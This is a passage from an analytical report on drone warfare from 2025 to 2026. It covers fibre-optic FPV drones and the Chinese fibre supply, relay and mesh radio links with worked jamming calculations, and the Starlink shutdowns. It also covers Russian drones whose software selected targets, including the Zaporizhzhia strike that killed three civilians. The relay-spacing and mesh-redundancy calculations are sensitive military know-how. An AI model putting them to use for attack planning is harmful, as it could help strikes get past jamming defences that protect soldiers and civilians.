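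Ukraine started later. In March 2025 Kyrylo Veres, who commands one of its best-known drone regiments, estimated that one in ten Ukrainian drone units used fibre effectively. Fibre drones rose from about a fifth of the National Guard's drones to 70% by September 2026, according to Vivdych. Dmytro Zhluktenko, the analyst and former pilot, wrote in May that fibre was still in use but "not as much as it used to be", because it had become expensive. Zhluktenko serves in a different force, which may have cut back while the Guard was still catching up.

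### Where the fibre comes from

Russia's only optical fibre factory, in Saransk, made about 4 million km a year until Ukrainian drones struck it in April and May 2025. It was still idle in March 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*. Ukraine doesn't make optical fibre either. Both countries depend on China, which produces more than 60% of the world's supply.

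The Washington Post found that Chinese shipments of optical fibre to Russia rose from 119,000 miles (about 190,000 km) in May 2025 to 328,000 miles (about 530,000 km) in August. That month China shipped only 72 miles (about 116 km) to Ukraine, enough for about six 20 km spools. Ukrainian workshops must have been getting fibre in other ways, and the Kyiv Independent found ready-made spools for sale to them on the Chinese marketplace AliExpress.

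It is hard to tell how much of Russia's fibre goes into drones, so fibre figures cannot be used to count them. 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026) reports that exports to Russia peaked at 717,500 km in November 2025, enough to fill about 36,000 spools of 20 km. Militarnyi reports that Russia consumed nearly 60 million km during 2025, about a tenth of world production, but even twelve months of exports at the November peak would total less than 9 million km. Trade statistics may count a multi-fibre cable as a single length, and the larger figure may include fibre for ordinary telecommunications.

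Fibre prices jumped in early 2026. Oleksiy Babenko, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, said on Militarnyi's livestream that 35 km of fibre alone cost about $700. Militarnyi reports that the price rose from $4 or $5 per kilometre to $20, and sometimes $30. Zhluktenko's unit used to pay $300 for a 50 km spool and by May was paying as much as $2,500. Russian buyers faced high prices too. When researchers at Nordsint (2026) posed as customers for the Russian military, a Chinese company accepted an order for 500 spools of 50 km at an average of $27.80 per kilometre. In November a Ukrainian manufacturer reported a tenfold increase, according to *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage* in Tom's Hardware.

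Data centres for artificial intelligence are a major cause of the fibre shortage. They connect their processors with optical links, and a large cluster can need tens of thousands of kilometres of cable or more. They compete with drone makers for the same type of fibre, which tolerates tight bends (DroneXL (2026)). This lets it fit into crowded server halls and onto small drone spools. Drone makers have also added to the shortage, which may last until at least 2027 according to industry estimates cited by Militarnyi.

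The price of fibre affects the choice between fibre and software. At $5 per kilometre, the fibre for a 20 km flight costs $100, as much as the more expensive terminal guidance modules described earlier. At $20 per kilometre, it costs $400, nearly the price of a complete Vyriy-10 drone with guidance built in. Roy Gardiner, a weapons researcher, told 404 Media that armies would move faster toward "at least partial autonomous control" as fibre drones became less available. The National Guard's 70% figure is evidence against his forecast so far. Buyers can also choose both fibre and software. The order Nordsint placed included modules that let a drone track vehicles and infantry.

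### Defences that don't depend on jamming

Defenders have gone back to physical obstacles and guns. Both armies have hung nets over long stretches of road. The nets stop some drones, but Russian pilots have flown others underneath them. Iryna Rybakova of Ukraine's 93rd Brigade told UNITED24 Media that nets also burn and melt. Some drones land beside a road, wait with their motors off and take off when a vehicle approaches. They can also hide under the nets. This tactic suits fibre-optic drones particularly well because a radio-controlled drone would often lose its signal on the ground.

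Rybakova's brigade usually sends two soldiers with shotguns on each pickup, one watching ahead and one behind. Mobile teams also patrol the routes that Russian drones use, and Russian pilots tend to avoid them. Soldiers travel more by day, when a drone is easier to see, and often walk, because pilots look mainly for vehicles. The Ukrainian unit Magyar's Birds claims to have used mobile radars to detect fibre drones several kilometres away, then sent its own drones to intercept them. CEPA notes that these radars have limited range and that the enemy can detect them.

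The fibre is hard to cut because it is nearly invisible and the drone may be kilometres past the point where someone finds it. In September 2025, military bloggers described a 150-metre fence of spinning barbed wire meant to catch and sever the fibre. A Ukrainian platoon commander had heard of electrically heated tungsten threads that break it on contact, but had not seen them used. Footage appears to show a bright beam burning through a Russian drone's fibre, though Khomenko treats the claim as an open question in *Russia Claims Ukraine Just Used a Laser*.

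The fibre can also give away the crew's position. It glints in sunlight, and several strands running from one spot mark a launch site, so Skhid recommended moving often. CEPA describes Ukrainian soldiers following fibres back to a Russian drone base and attacking it. Following a fibre probably gets harder as strands accumulate, because searchers have to pick out a fresh one from hundreds of old ones.

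The fibre is not reeled back in after a flight. If 50,000 drones a month each unwound 10 km, they would leave 500,000 km of it on the ground monthly. Sutea describes vast areas of Ukrainian farmland and forest littered with fibre, and soldiers told CEPA that it had stopped vehicles by wrapping around their wheels.

### Hezbollah and other users

*Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* (Stracquadanio, 2026) reports that in late March 2026 Hezbollah, the Iran-backed armed group in Lebanon, released its first video of a fibre drone hitting an Israeli tank. The military analyst Samuel Bendett thought Russian forces had probably trained Iranians to use small drones, and some of that expertise may have reached Hezbollah. The group could also learn from the many videos and published accounts of the war in Ukraine.

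After a ceasefire in mid-April, fibre FPV drones became Hezbollah's main weapon against Israeli troops in southern Lebanon. By August the group had claimed more than 70 attacks with explosive drones of all kinds since the beginning of March (Crissy (2026), in *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops*). Although Israel had tested more than 100 countermeasures, a drone seriously wounded an officer and two soldiers that month. Diamond (2026), in *Israel’s military and tech industry race to counter Hezbollah’s latest threat*, describes footage of drones reaching their targets undetected, including a Merkava tank's weak spot.

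A military expert close to Hezbollah estimated that each drone costs $300 to $400. At the prices Ukrainian manufacturers paid in 2026, 30 km of fibre alone would cost $600. Either the estimate is too low, or Hezbollah usually uses much shorter spools or bought them earlier or more cheaply.

Other forces have adopted the technology. 404 Media reports that Iran used fibre drones against American targets in March 2026 and destroyed a Black Hawk helicopter parked in Iraq. Sutea lists Sudanese militias, Mexican cartels and China's army among those reportedly adding them to their arsenals. A group without a large software industry can buy the parts and train pilots on simulators, without having to collect images of enemy vehicles to train recognition software.

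## 2024 to 2026: relays, mesh radio and satellite links

Optical fibre is too heavy for a one-way attack drone that flies hundreds of kilometres, so an operator can steer one only by radio. The radio link can survive more jamming if the drone receives its commands from a transmitter that is better placed than the operator's own antenna, such as one on a nearby drone, a network of drones or a satellite.

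### A second drone as a relay

A relay receives the operator's signal and passes it on. Its first advantage is height. An operator and a drone both 2 metres above the ground lose contact at about 12 km, but a relay at 100 metres can reach either of them from up to 47 km away. Its height also lets signals pass over many of the trees and buildings that would block a direct link. *Networking the Shahed*, Luftlage's analysis of Russian drone links, notes that relays were already widely used in Ukraine to keep contact at very low altitude.

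The second advantage is a shorter last hop. In the worked example, with the operator 10 km from a target that a 10-watt jammer protects, suppose a relay with a 1-watt transmitter follows 2 km behind the attack drone. Its signal always travels 2 km, so the jamming ratio reaches the link's limit of 100 when

10 × (2 / x)² = 100

which gives x ≈ 0.63 km. The drone is then 25 seconds from impact instead of 96. A pilot whose software can lock on at 1 km now has about 15 seconds to spare, instead of losing contact before the lock.

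Following more closely might seem better still, but the relay has a receiver of its own. It loses the operator 2.4 km from the jammer, just as the attack drone did. A relay 1 km behind reaches that point while the attack drone is still 1.4 km from the target. For a relay that follows d km behind, the pilot loses control at whichever of these distances is larger:

d / 3.16 or 2.4 − d

The two are equal when d is about 1.8 km, and contact then lasts until the drone is 0.58 km from the target. A distance of 2 km is therefore nearly optimal for a single relay in this model. A stronger transmitter or a directional antenna on the first hop would let the relay follow the drone more closely.

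The relay requires an extra aircraft and usually someone to fly it, though it can serve several attacks if it survives. It adds delay because it has to receive and resend every command and all the video. It also transmits from a height, so a sensitive receiver on the ground could detect a relay flying at 100 metres from as far as 47 km away. If the enemy shoots it down, every pilot depending on it loses contact.

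Both armies use relay drones, according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026). Some are also carrier drones, or "motherships", which take small FPV drones forward and release them to save their batteries for the attack. A Russian military blogger cited by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) observed that Ukraine widely used heavy multicopters as relays and carriers at once. There is little other public evidence about Ukraine's relays. A Russian company has presented the RD-8, a carrier that holds two FPV drones and reportedly works up to 150 km away over radio, Starlink or mobile phone networks.

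### From a chain to a mesh

A chain of relays fails when any one relay fails. In a mesh network, each radio can connect to several others, and software keeps choosing a route based on which neighbours are available, how good the connections are and how much traffic they carry. Militarnyi's *What is a Mesh Network and Its Role in the Military* (2026) explains that if one radio drops out, its neighbours send the data another way. In an interview for Moroziuk's *'Very difficult to defeat'* (2026), Michael Bohnert, a researcher at the think tank RAND, compared a mesh network to several bucket brigades standing side by side and passing buckets across as well as forward.

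Extra routes make a relay network more likely to work. Suppose a signal has to pass through three stages, and each relay has a 70% chance of surviving the flight. With one relay at each stage, the chain works 34% of the time (0.7³). With three relays at each stage, each able to pass data to any relay in the next stage, the chance that a given stage works rises to 97% (1 − 0.3³), and the whole network works 92% of the time.

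Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio expert who was advising the government by 2026, has said that Russia's network can still relay after losing 80% of its drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *For first time, Russia merged two separate drone types*. The network would have to start with many drones for this to be possible. In the same model, if each drone has a 20% chance of survival, three relays per stage would leave a working connection only 12% of the time. Ten per stage, or thirty drones in all, would raise this to 71%. The real odds are probably worse, because air defences tend to destroy nearby drones together.

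Each hop also reduces capacity. Radios sharing a channel take turns, so three hops deliver roughly a third of the data that one hop could. Beskrestnov said in UNITED24 Media's *Russia builds drone relay chains to hit Ukraine’s rear areas* that Russian crews were in practice limited to two or three relays because the connection slows and the delay grows. The delay matters most against moving targets. If the video arrives half a second late, a car travelling at 20 metres per second is already 10 metres from where the operator sees it.

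### Satellites and smuggled terminals

A drone with a satellite link doesn't need a long chain of relay drones. Its terminal exchanges signals with a satellite, which connects it to the operator through ground stations and the internet. SpaceX's Starlink uses thousands of satellites a few hundred kilometres up. Its terminals aim a narrow beam at the sky, so a jammer on the ground is mostly outside the beam.

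Starlink's low orbit is important for steering because it shortens the delay between a command and the video showing its effect. Older communications satellites orbit about 36,000 km above the equator, so a command takes about 0.24 seconds to travel up and down at the speed of light, and the video takes as long to return. Starlink's satellites are close enough to cut this travel time to a few thousandths of a second. Russia had no equivalent. Kolomychenko (2026) writes in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* that one Russian satellite system could send only short text messages, and that another was slow because its satellites were in the higher orbit.

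Ukraine used Starlink officially from 2022, and from 2023 used it in a control system for long-range air and sea drones. Russian units began obtaining smuggled terminals in 2023, through Central Asia and the Persian Gulf, mainly to send drone footage to their headquarters. Before they put the terminals on drones, they tried mobile phone modems with Ukrainian SIM cards. Ukraine responded by disabling SIM cards that moved too fast to be in a car or train. Luftlage found no evidence that Russian operators had ever had continuous real-time control of a Geran drone over the phone network.

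In autumn 2025 the Rubicon drone group began fitting Starlink terminals to Molniyas, which let them hunt targets 20 to 80 km behind Ukrainian lines, according to Meduza. ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) reports that Russian crews then attacked trucks, fuel tankers and other vehicles on the highway between Pavlohrad and Pokrovsk in January 2026. They also put terminals on the BM-35, a larger attack drone with a range of up to 500 km, and flew some of them over Kyiv. Until then, Russia had few ways to hit a moving truck that far behind the front, because missiles were too expensive and a Geran flying to stored coordinates can't follow a vehicle.

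At Ukraine's request, SpaceX introduced a speed limit on 1 February that would restart any terminal in Ukraine that exceeded 90 km/h for two minutes. Many Ukrainian soldiers used terminals that they or volunteers had bought, so the army had to register these before SpaceX could block the rest. Ukraine then gave SpaceX a list of registered terminals, and on 5 February SpaceX cut off the others, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research centre. Two years earlier, Mykhailo Fedorov, who became defence minister in 2026, had warned that switching off Starlink near the front would be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's own drones.

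The effect on Russia was immediate but limited. ISW quotes a Ukrainian brigade spokesperson in the Zaporizhzhia sector who reported fewer Russian assaults and FPV flights. In *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’* (Post, 2026), a Ukrainian deputy battalion commander near Lyman said that Russian pilots had gone back to passing information by radio, "and I can intercept those messages". Kolomychenko expected slower coordination but no collapse, since Russian troops still had ordinary radios and cables. A Ukrainian drone commander told the BBC that Russia would need about six months to find a substitute.

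### Chinese modems and the return to mesh

Before the Starlink shutdown, Russian engineers had already tried mesh modems on the Gerbera, a cheap decoy drone, and by mid-2025 they had put the same type on Gerans with cameras. Tatarigami of Frontelligence Insight, in an investigation summarised by Euromaidan Press, describes mesh as Russia's second major adaptation after fibre and finds that the shutdown accelerated it. Losing Starlink therefore pushed Russia toward another link as well as toward software that works without one.

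A typical attack begins at a ground station near the front or the border. Drones flying near the border connect to it and pass the signal to others deeper inside Ukraine. Gerberas make good relays because they cost much less than Gerans and look similar on radar. A licensing restriction had previously prevented Russian operators from controlling Molniyas through Gerberas, but in August 2026 Ukraine documented them doing so for the first time.

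The modems come from China. *China's drone modem pipeline* (Zayakin and Ryan X, 2026) traces one from a Gerbera to Shenzhen Xingkai Technology. An investigator from Nordsint then posed as a supplier to the Russian factory that builds Gerans, and Xingkai sent an invoice of about $2.87 million for 500 identical modems, or $5,740 each. That is 8% of the $70,000 that Ukrainian intelligence estimates a Geran-2 costs. It is also about thirteen times the cost of a Ukrainian FPV drone with terminal guidance, so the modem makes sense mainly on larger aircraft or where one relay can serve several cheap drones.

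Beskrestnov recalled intelligence reports that Russia was in talks to buy hundreds of thousands of mesh modems, according to Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* (2026). He had considered the number unrealistic until he began finding the modems "everywhere". Russia launches about 5,000 Gerans a month, or 60,000 a year, so an order that large would have to cover other drones or several years of launches. Most Gerans had no such link; The Insider reported in May 2026 that the majority still flew to programmed coordinates without human control.

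### How far away an operator could still watch

Strikes on moving targets and footage from the drones' cameras give the best evidence of how far the video reached.

| Attack or estimate | Distance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish cargo ship near Odesa, 12 December 2025 | About 70 km from Russian-held territory | Luftlage |
| Moving train near Korosten, December 2025 | 50 to 80 km from Belarus | ISW (lower figure), Luftlage (higher) |
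| Energy sites near Pryluky, footage published 25 December 2025 | About 140 km from Belarus or Russia | Luftlage |
| Stable connection, summer 2026 | 150 to 175 km from the last ground station | KI Insights |

The last figure comes from KI Insights, a Kyiv analysis group that studies captured equipment, and was reported in Militarnyi's *Russia Extends Drone Control Range to 175 km Using Mesh Networks* (2026). The group says this is about twice the range documented in 2025, which fits the attacks on the ship and the train but not the footage from Pryluky. Russia may have reached 140 km occasionally in 2025 and regularly only in 2026. The range is measured from the last ground station. The operator can be much farther back, connected to that station by cable, which would explain reports of people steering drones from hundreds of kilometres away.

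KI Insights attributes much of the gain to new radio towers near the front and along the Belarusian border. By April 2026, guided Shaheds could reach Kyiv, Poltava, Dnipro, Kryvyi Rih, Odesa and Mykolaiv, according to Beskrestnov in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine warns of Russian drones using relay networks for long-range attacks* (2026).

On 29 September Russia released video of a jet-powered Geran-5 hitting the Inkom business centre in Kyiv. Beskrestnov told reporters that a second drone had circled nearly 3 km above, relaying the signal and filming the strike. By the horizon formula, a drone at 3,000 metres has line of sight to a 30-metre tower from about 250 km away, compared with about 64 km for a drone that has dived to 100 metres. A few days later Beskrestnov suspected hidden repeaters inside the city (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Hidden repeaters may enable online Shahed guidance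 over Kyiv* (2026)), but his account of the Inkom strike doesn't require any.

Video can help an operator recognise civilians, but the operator may still attack them. On 1 February 2026, Shaheds hit a bus carrying miners near Ternivka and killed at least 12 people. Beskrestnov reported that the drones had mesh modems that let Russian operators control them in flight.

### Links that a supplier can end

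A satellite company can switch off a terminal that is already on the battlefield, whereas modems generally keep working even if their maker refuses new orders. Russia therefore depends on Xingkai less immediately than it did on Starlink, but it has to keep buying modems because each one-way drone destroys its own when it explodes. Zayakin and Ryan X estimate that Xingkai has about half the market for the high-power modems in Gerberas and Gerans. Ukrainian investigators have also found routers from a second Chinese company, so sanctions on one firm might only shift orders to another. Tatarigami recommends targeting the whole supply chain.

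Ukraine's dependence on satellite links became obvious in October 2026. By then, Ukraine was using Starshield, SpaceX's military network, to steer drones to Russian depots and command posts up to 125 miles (200 km) behind the front, according to *Zelensky adviser slams Musk over claims Ukraine violated Starlink terms* (Cook, 2026). That month, without notice, the links stopped working properly on fast-moving drones. *Musk pushed Trump to slow Starlink in Ukraine, weakening air defenses* (Murdoch, 2026), citing an article in The Telegraph, reports that Ukrainian units called off some missions and had more trouble intercepting jet-powered Russian drones. The disruption lasted more than a week (CBS News, *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service*, 2026).

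Nobody has publicly settled who gave the Starshield order. Musk said that the US government controlled Starshield and any limits on it, and that SpaceX had closed a "loophole" through which Ukraine used the civilian service for attacks. Beskrestnov replied that the civilian service was useless for strikes beyond the immediate front, because SpaceX capped it at speeds as low as 70 km/h over Ukraine and didn't offer it over Russia. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*, cites Reuters' sources, who traced the order to the White House. The article also cites a senior US official who denied that the president had requested this.

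Accounts also conflict on whether the speed limit was lifted. Fedorov, by then out of office, announced on 14 October that service for fast-moving terminals was back (Meduza's *‘Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the U.S. government.’* (2026)). On 24 October President Zelensky said that Ukraine again had the speeds it needed, while Beskrestnov told the Associated Press that a limit of 100 mph (160 km/h) remained.

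The Irish Times' *Ukraine seeks Musk's go-ahead to use Starlink-equipped drones inside Russia* (2026) reports that Musk cut off Starlink access during a Ukrainian operation in 2022. The Kyiv Independent's *Musk opposes allowing Ukraine to use Starlink for strikes on Russia* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he still opposed its use for strikes deep inside Russia. Ukraine could reduce the risk of losing access by using its own mesh radio. Militarnyi found that Ukrainian drones, ground robots and army radios use mesh radio, but that there is little public information about it, partly because satellite control has been a strong competitor.

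### What it takes to jam a mesh

Defenders can stop an attack by one drone in a mesh without jamming every drone in it. The attacking drone has to receive commands, and if a jammer near the target overwhelms its receiver, it can't receive them by any route. Euromaidan Press writes that defenders have to jam all the drones in a mesh, which may be true of shutting down the entire network.

The relay above the target can also be jammed. Suppose it circles 3 km above a jammer of the same power, and its link again tolerates a ratio of 100. It can receive commands from another drone up to 30 km away. If the jammer is ten times as powerful, that distance falls to about 9.5 km. The attackers can make the signal harder to suppress by flying the drones closer together, as Beskrestnov has observed Shaheds doing during strikes. But covering the same distance with shorter hops takes more relays, and each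 one slows the video. Stronger jamming can therefore make a mesh less useful even when it doesn't cut the connection.

Drones in a mesh are also easier to detect than a drone flying to stored coordinates without transmitting. Every node transmits, so Ukrainian receivers can detect the drones as they approach. The ground stations transmit too, but attacking them may endanger civilians. Zelensky said in December 2025 that Russia had put some on the roofs of residential buildings in Belarus.

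By December 2026 Ukraine seemed to have got better at jamming Russian drones' radio links over Kyiv. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, Beskrestnov described two jamming "domes" over the city, one against satellite navigation and one against radio control. If the radio-control jamming works as well as he claims, it has improved since September, when a Russian operator steered a drone into the Inkom building. But on 2 December Russian drones killed at least nine people in and around Kyiv. Beskrestnov said the drones still getting through had autonomous guidance, which needs neither signal, and were hitting the city practically at random.

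## 2025 to 2026: drones that choose their own targets

Ukrainian officials and journalists often use "autonomous guidance", or simply "AI", both for drones that only navigate by themselves and for autonomous weapons that also choose their targets.

The Tyuvik, a Russian light attack drone with homing software, went into serial production in May 2025. Its developers said it could strike by itself once an operator had chosen the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian investigators concluded that no operator had chosen that drone's target.

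### The strike of 6 July 2026

The drone was a Molniya, which looks like a model aeroplane. Militarnyi's *Lightning 13* puts the price of the Molniya-2 at up to $1,600. A pilot wearing goggles usually flies it using a camera in its nose. Russian crews had already tried optical fibre, Starlink and relay drones to keep the pilot connected to the drone.

In the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reconstructs the attack from accounts by Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators. Operators had programmed the Molniya drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software was to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise.

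The drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded against a wall before reaching the tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with a self-targeting system.

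On this account, people chose the petrol station and the software chose only among the objects there, which is a much smaller choice than searching a district for something to attack. The deaths resulted from a failure to avoid a wall, not from the software mistaking a person for a tank. The same failure could happen to a drone under terminal guidance after a pilot's lock. A pilot with working video might have seen the wall or the student and turned away, but might also have carried on. Russian operators could reportedly control the drones that hit the miners' bus near Ternivka in February.

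Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been trying out these drones on pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, and on military recruitment centres, but they didn't know why. One possible reason is that tanks and pumps are convenient test objects, since they look much the same everywhere and don't move. People had decided to send explosives to petrol stations in a city before any software chose a target.

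### The evidence for onboard selection

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's article, lists the investigators' reasons for believing the drones had no pilot. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting. Inside such drones, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia makes for robotics and image processing. Ukrainian officials said the computer was unencrypted, so experts could view its stored terrain images and read code that showed which kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack.

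No single finding proves onboard target selection, because each fits at least one other kind of drone:

| Finding | Pilot on a radio link | Navigation to a fixed point only | Onboard target selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No antenna, no transmissions | Ruled out | Fits | Fits |
| Stored terrain images | Fits, as a backup | Fits | Fits |
| Jetson Orin computer | Fits, for terminal guidance | Fits, but more powerful than necessary | Fits |
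| Code for recognising kinds of target | Fits, for terminal guidance | No obvious purpose | Fits |

The missing antenna and the code that recognises propane tanks are much stronger evidence together than separately. Without an antenna, no pilot could have marked a target by radio during the flight, and a drone that only had to reach a point on a map would have no use for the recognition code. A fibre-optic drone also flies without transmitting, but it carries a spool of cable, and neither Kramer nor Meduza mentions one.

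The classification would also depend on whether planners had loaded pictures of a particular tank at that station. If they had, a human chose the object and the software only had to find it. dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizia* describes the code as containing "target templates", which could mean pictures of a particular object or a general category. Kramer's sources spoke of types of target, which suggests a category. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone more modestly than most, as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

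All of the analysis comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in publicising both Russian attacks on civilians and the Western parts in Russian weapons. Officials showed The New York Times the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones. Its journalists photographed the computers inside and sent the pictures to Nvidia, which confirmed that they showed a Jetson Orin. This independently confirms the hardware, but not the code or anything the drones did in flight. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

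It is also unclear which drone's computer the experts read. Kramer refers to the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", while The Insider writes that Ukrainian experts had found the computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. If the readable code came from another Molniya, the conclusion about the fatal one depends on how similar the two were. They may well have been identical, since the drones in the group were all silent and others over the city had the same equipment.

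Bondar considered the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The code is better proof, if the officials described it accurately, because the module has many uses. These modules cost a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia says it sells them to students, developers and startups, but not in Russia, where resellers supply them. Analysts who examined a Jetson in a Shahed in 2025 thought it did a different job. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* reports that they compared it to a missile's seeker, which steers the weapon onto its target at the end of its flight.

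Onboard target selection is therefore the most likely explanation for the Zaporizhzhia drone's behavior, though independent experts would still have to examine the code to settle the question. The case is far better documented than the Kargu-2's attacks in Libya.

### From the V2U to the Molniya

The Molniya's equipment came from an earlier Russian drone, the V2U. Euromaidan Press' *New Russian AI drones outsmart Ukraine’s electronic warfare* (2025) lists a Jetson module, a 14-megapixel camera, more than 100 gigabytes of storage and a laser rangefinder, which measured the height of the ground for the drone to compare with a map. Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio expert, had noticed V2Us flying in groups of two to six and suspected that they were coordinating.

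The V2U could also connect to the mobile phone network, and Militarnyi later reported a V2U with a Chinese mesh modem. An operator could therefore have chosen or approved its targets, at least while it was connected, so its recognition hardware alone did not show that it chose them itself. According to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Russian troops used V2Us to attack petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. Ukraine dates the tests over Zaporizhzhia to the same month.

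On 1 July, five days before the fatal strike, Beskrestnov announced that a Molniya with only a camera and a computer, and no control antenna, had attacked an important Ukrainian site. Internetua's *"Це поганий знак"* (2026) ("A bad sign") reports that he recognised this arrangement from the V2U, which he believed Russia was using to train a neural network. He expected navigation, target search and attack all to become autonomous.

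Nobody has published a reliable count of these drones. Two days after Beskrestnov's announcement, *Kremlin Employing AI-Controlled Attack, Recce Drones Over Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that Russia had begun using the autonomous Molniya in large numbers in the region. Seven weeks later, Kramer still called the system experimental. Both could be right, since Russia sent the drones in waves and may test weapons by launching them in large numbers.

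Beskrestnov said on 7 July that Russian forces had begun using AI on ordinary Molniyas "on all fronts", and that Ukraine shot down 30,000 Molniyas a month (NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*). That figure includes Molniyas without AI, and much of the AI may be terminal guidance. In www1.ru's *"Molniya-2" drones, invulnerable to electronic warfare, have received a new combat function* (2026), a Russian crew member with the call sign Artist said that within about 500 metres of its destination, the drone could fly by itself and finish the attack even if communication failed. He recommended this function for beginners, who find the dive difficult. It could be either terminal guidance or onboard target selection, depending on whether the operator marks the target before the link fails.

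The autonomous Molniya has no radio link for Ukrainian soldiers to jam, and their radio detectors give no warning of it, but they can still shoot it down. *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Ivan Fedorov, the head of the Zaporizhzhia regional military administration, announced the first confirmed shoot-down in July.

### Gerans that navigate by camera

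The fullest public account of autonomy in Russia's long-range weapons is a November 2026 study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, and AIN, a technology news site. It traces Russian interest in the subject to the first years of the invasion. In 2022 Dmitry Gavrilov, a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, spoke publicly about drone cameras and navigation without satellites. His name later appeared on patents for recognising military equipment automatically and guiding aircraft. In 2023 a co-founder of the drone maker Albatros told Russia's defence ministry about talks with a software team over guidance for FPV drones.

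The study links each function to the computer it needs. A module called Susanin, which works out a drone's position using an ordinary camera, can run on a single-board computer such as the Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap device popular with hobbyists. Russia uses Susanin on the Molniya and on two jet-powered one-way attack drones, the Geran-4 and Geran-5. Computers of similar power can keep a drone on a target that an operator has marked. Finding and classifying possible targets takes more computing power, and Molfar names the Jetson Orin as a suitable commercial product.

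A Susanin module in a Geran's wreckage is therefore evidence only of self-navigation. A Jetson is evidence that the weapon could recognise targets, although the computer can also do the simpler jobs. On 12 August, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a Jetson in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The agency published markings showing that the computer was made in March 2025, after Western export restrictions took effect. It inferred only that the missile might use AI.

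Molfar argues that the software can already find, classify and attack an object, and that the only step left to full autonomy is for people to drop the requirement that an operator confirm the attack. According to the study, dropping it would have a military advantage, because a drone that recognises vehicles could hunt moving ones deep behind the front without Starlink or a chain of relays.

Some Ukrainian officials have said that Russian drones began choosing their own targets in 2025. Major General Vladyslav Klochkov described a Shahed variant, the MS001, as a platform that "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands", according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Beskrestnov, who regularly examines drone wreckage, still called AI target recognition on Shaheds "a question of time" in his September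 2026 interview with the technology outlet DOU. If Klochkov was right, Russia had at most a few such drones, and Beskrestnov did not count them. More probably, Klochkov overstated what the drone's computer was doing. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* also describes a gradual move toward autonomous decisions, strongest in weapons used near the front.

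### Kyiv, 2 December 2026

Russian drones attacked Kyiv and the surrounding region throughout 2 December. At about 4 p.m. they struck the historic centre near the National Opera and damaged the German embassy. UNITED24 Media reports at least nine dead and 49 injured in the attack on the capital.

That day Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to President Zelensky on defence technology, wrote on Facebook that the only Shaheds still getting through Kyiv's two jamming zones were those with autonomous guidance, and that these were striking almost at random. Ukraine depended on imported missiles to shoot them down.

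He does not say in his post whether the drones chose their own targets. "Autonomous guidance" could mean a Susanin or something like it, and there are two reasons to think it does. Three months earlier, Beskrestnov had described target recognition on Shaheds as a future development, and in November Molfar found camera navigation on the newer Gerans. But the drones could have changed in those three months, and nobody has published an examination of wreckage from 2 December.

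Strikes that look random are weak evidence for either function. A drone that has lost satellite navigation and relies on inertial sensors drifts off course. If it enters a jammed zone 30 km from its target and holds a heading that is wrong by one degree, it misses by about 500 metres, enough to hit a different street in a city centre. Camera navigation should correct the drift, but it can fail in haze or poor light. Software that chose its own targets badly might produce a similar pattern of damage, as might a crew that had entered the city as a target and didn't much care which building the drone hit.

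The casualty figures are inconclusive because they cover the whole attack. No source attributes the deaths to drones with a particular kind of guidance, and falling debris or drones that jamming had pushed off course may have caused some of them. Only Beskrestnov's post supports the claim that jamming had stopped the other drones, and he was defending the government's record on a day when people had died.

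Still, if he is right, the jamming took away Russia's more accurate ways of aiming at Kyiv, but the remaining drones were still exploding among buildings.

### Ukraine's tests and the Bumblebee

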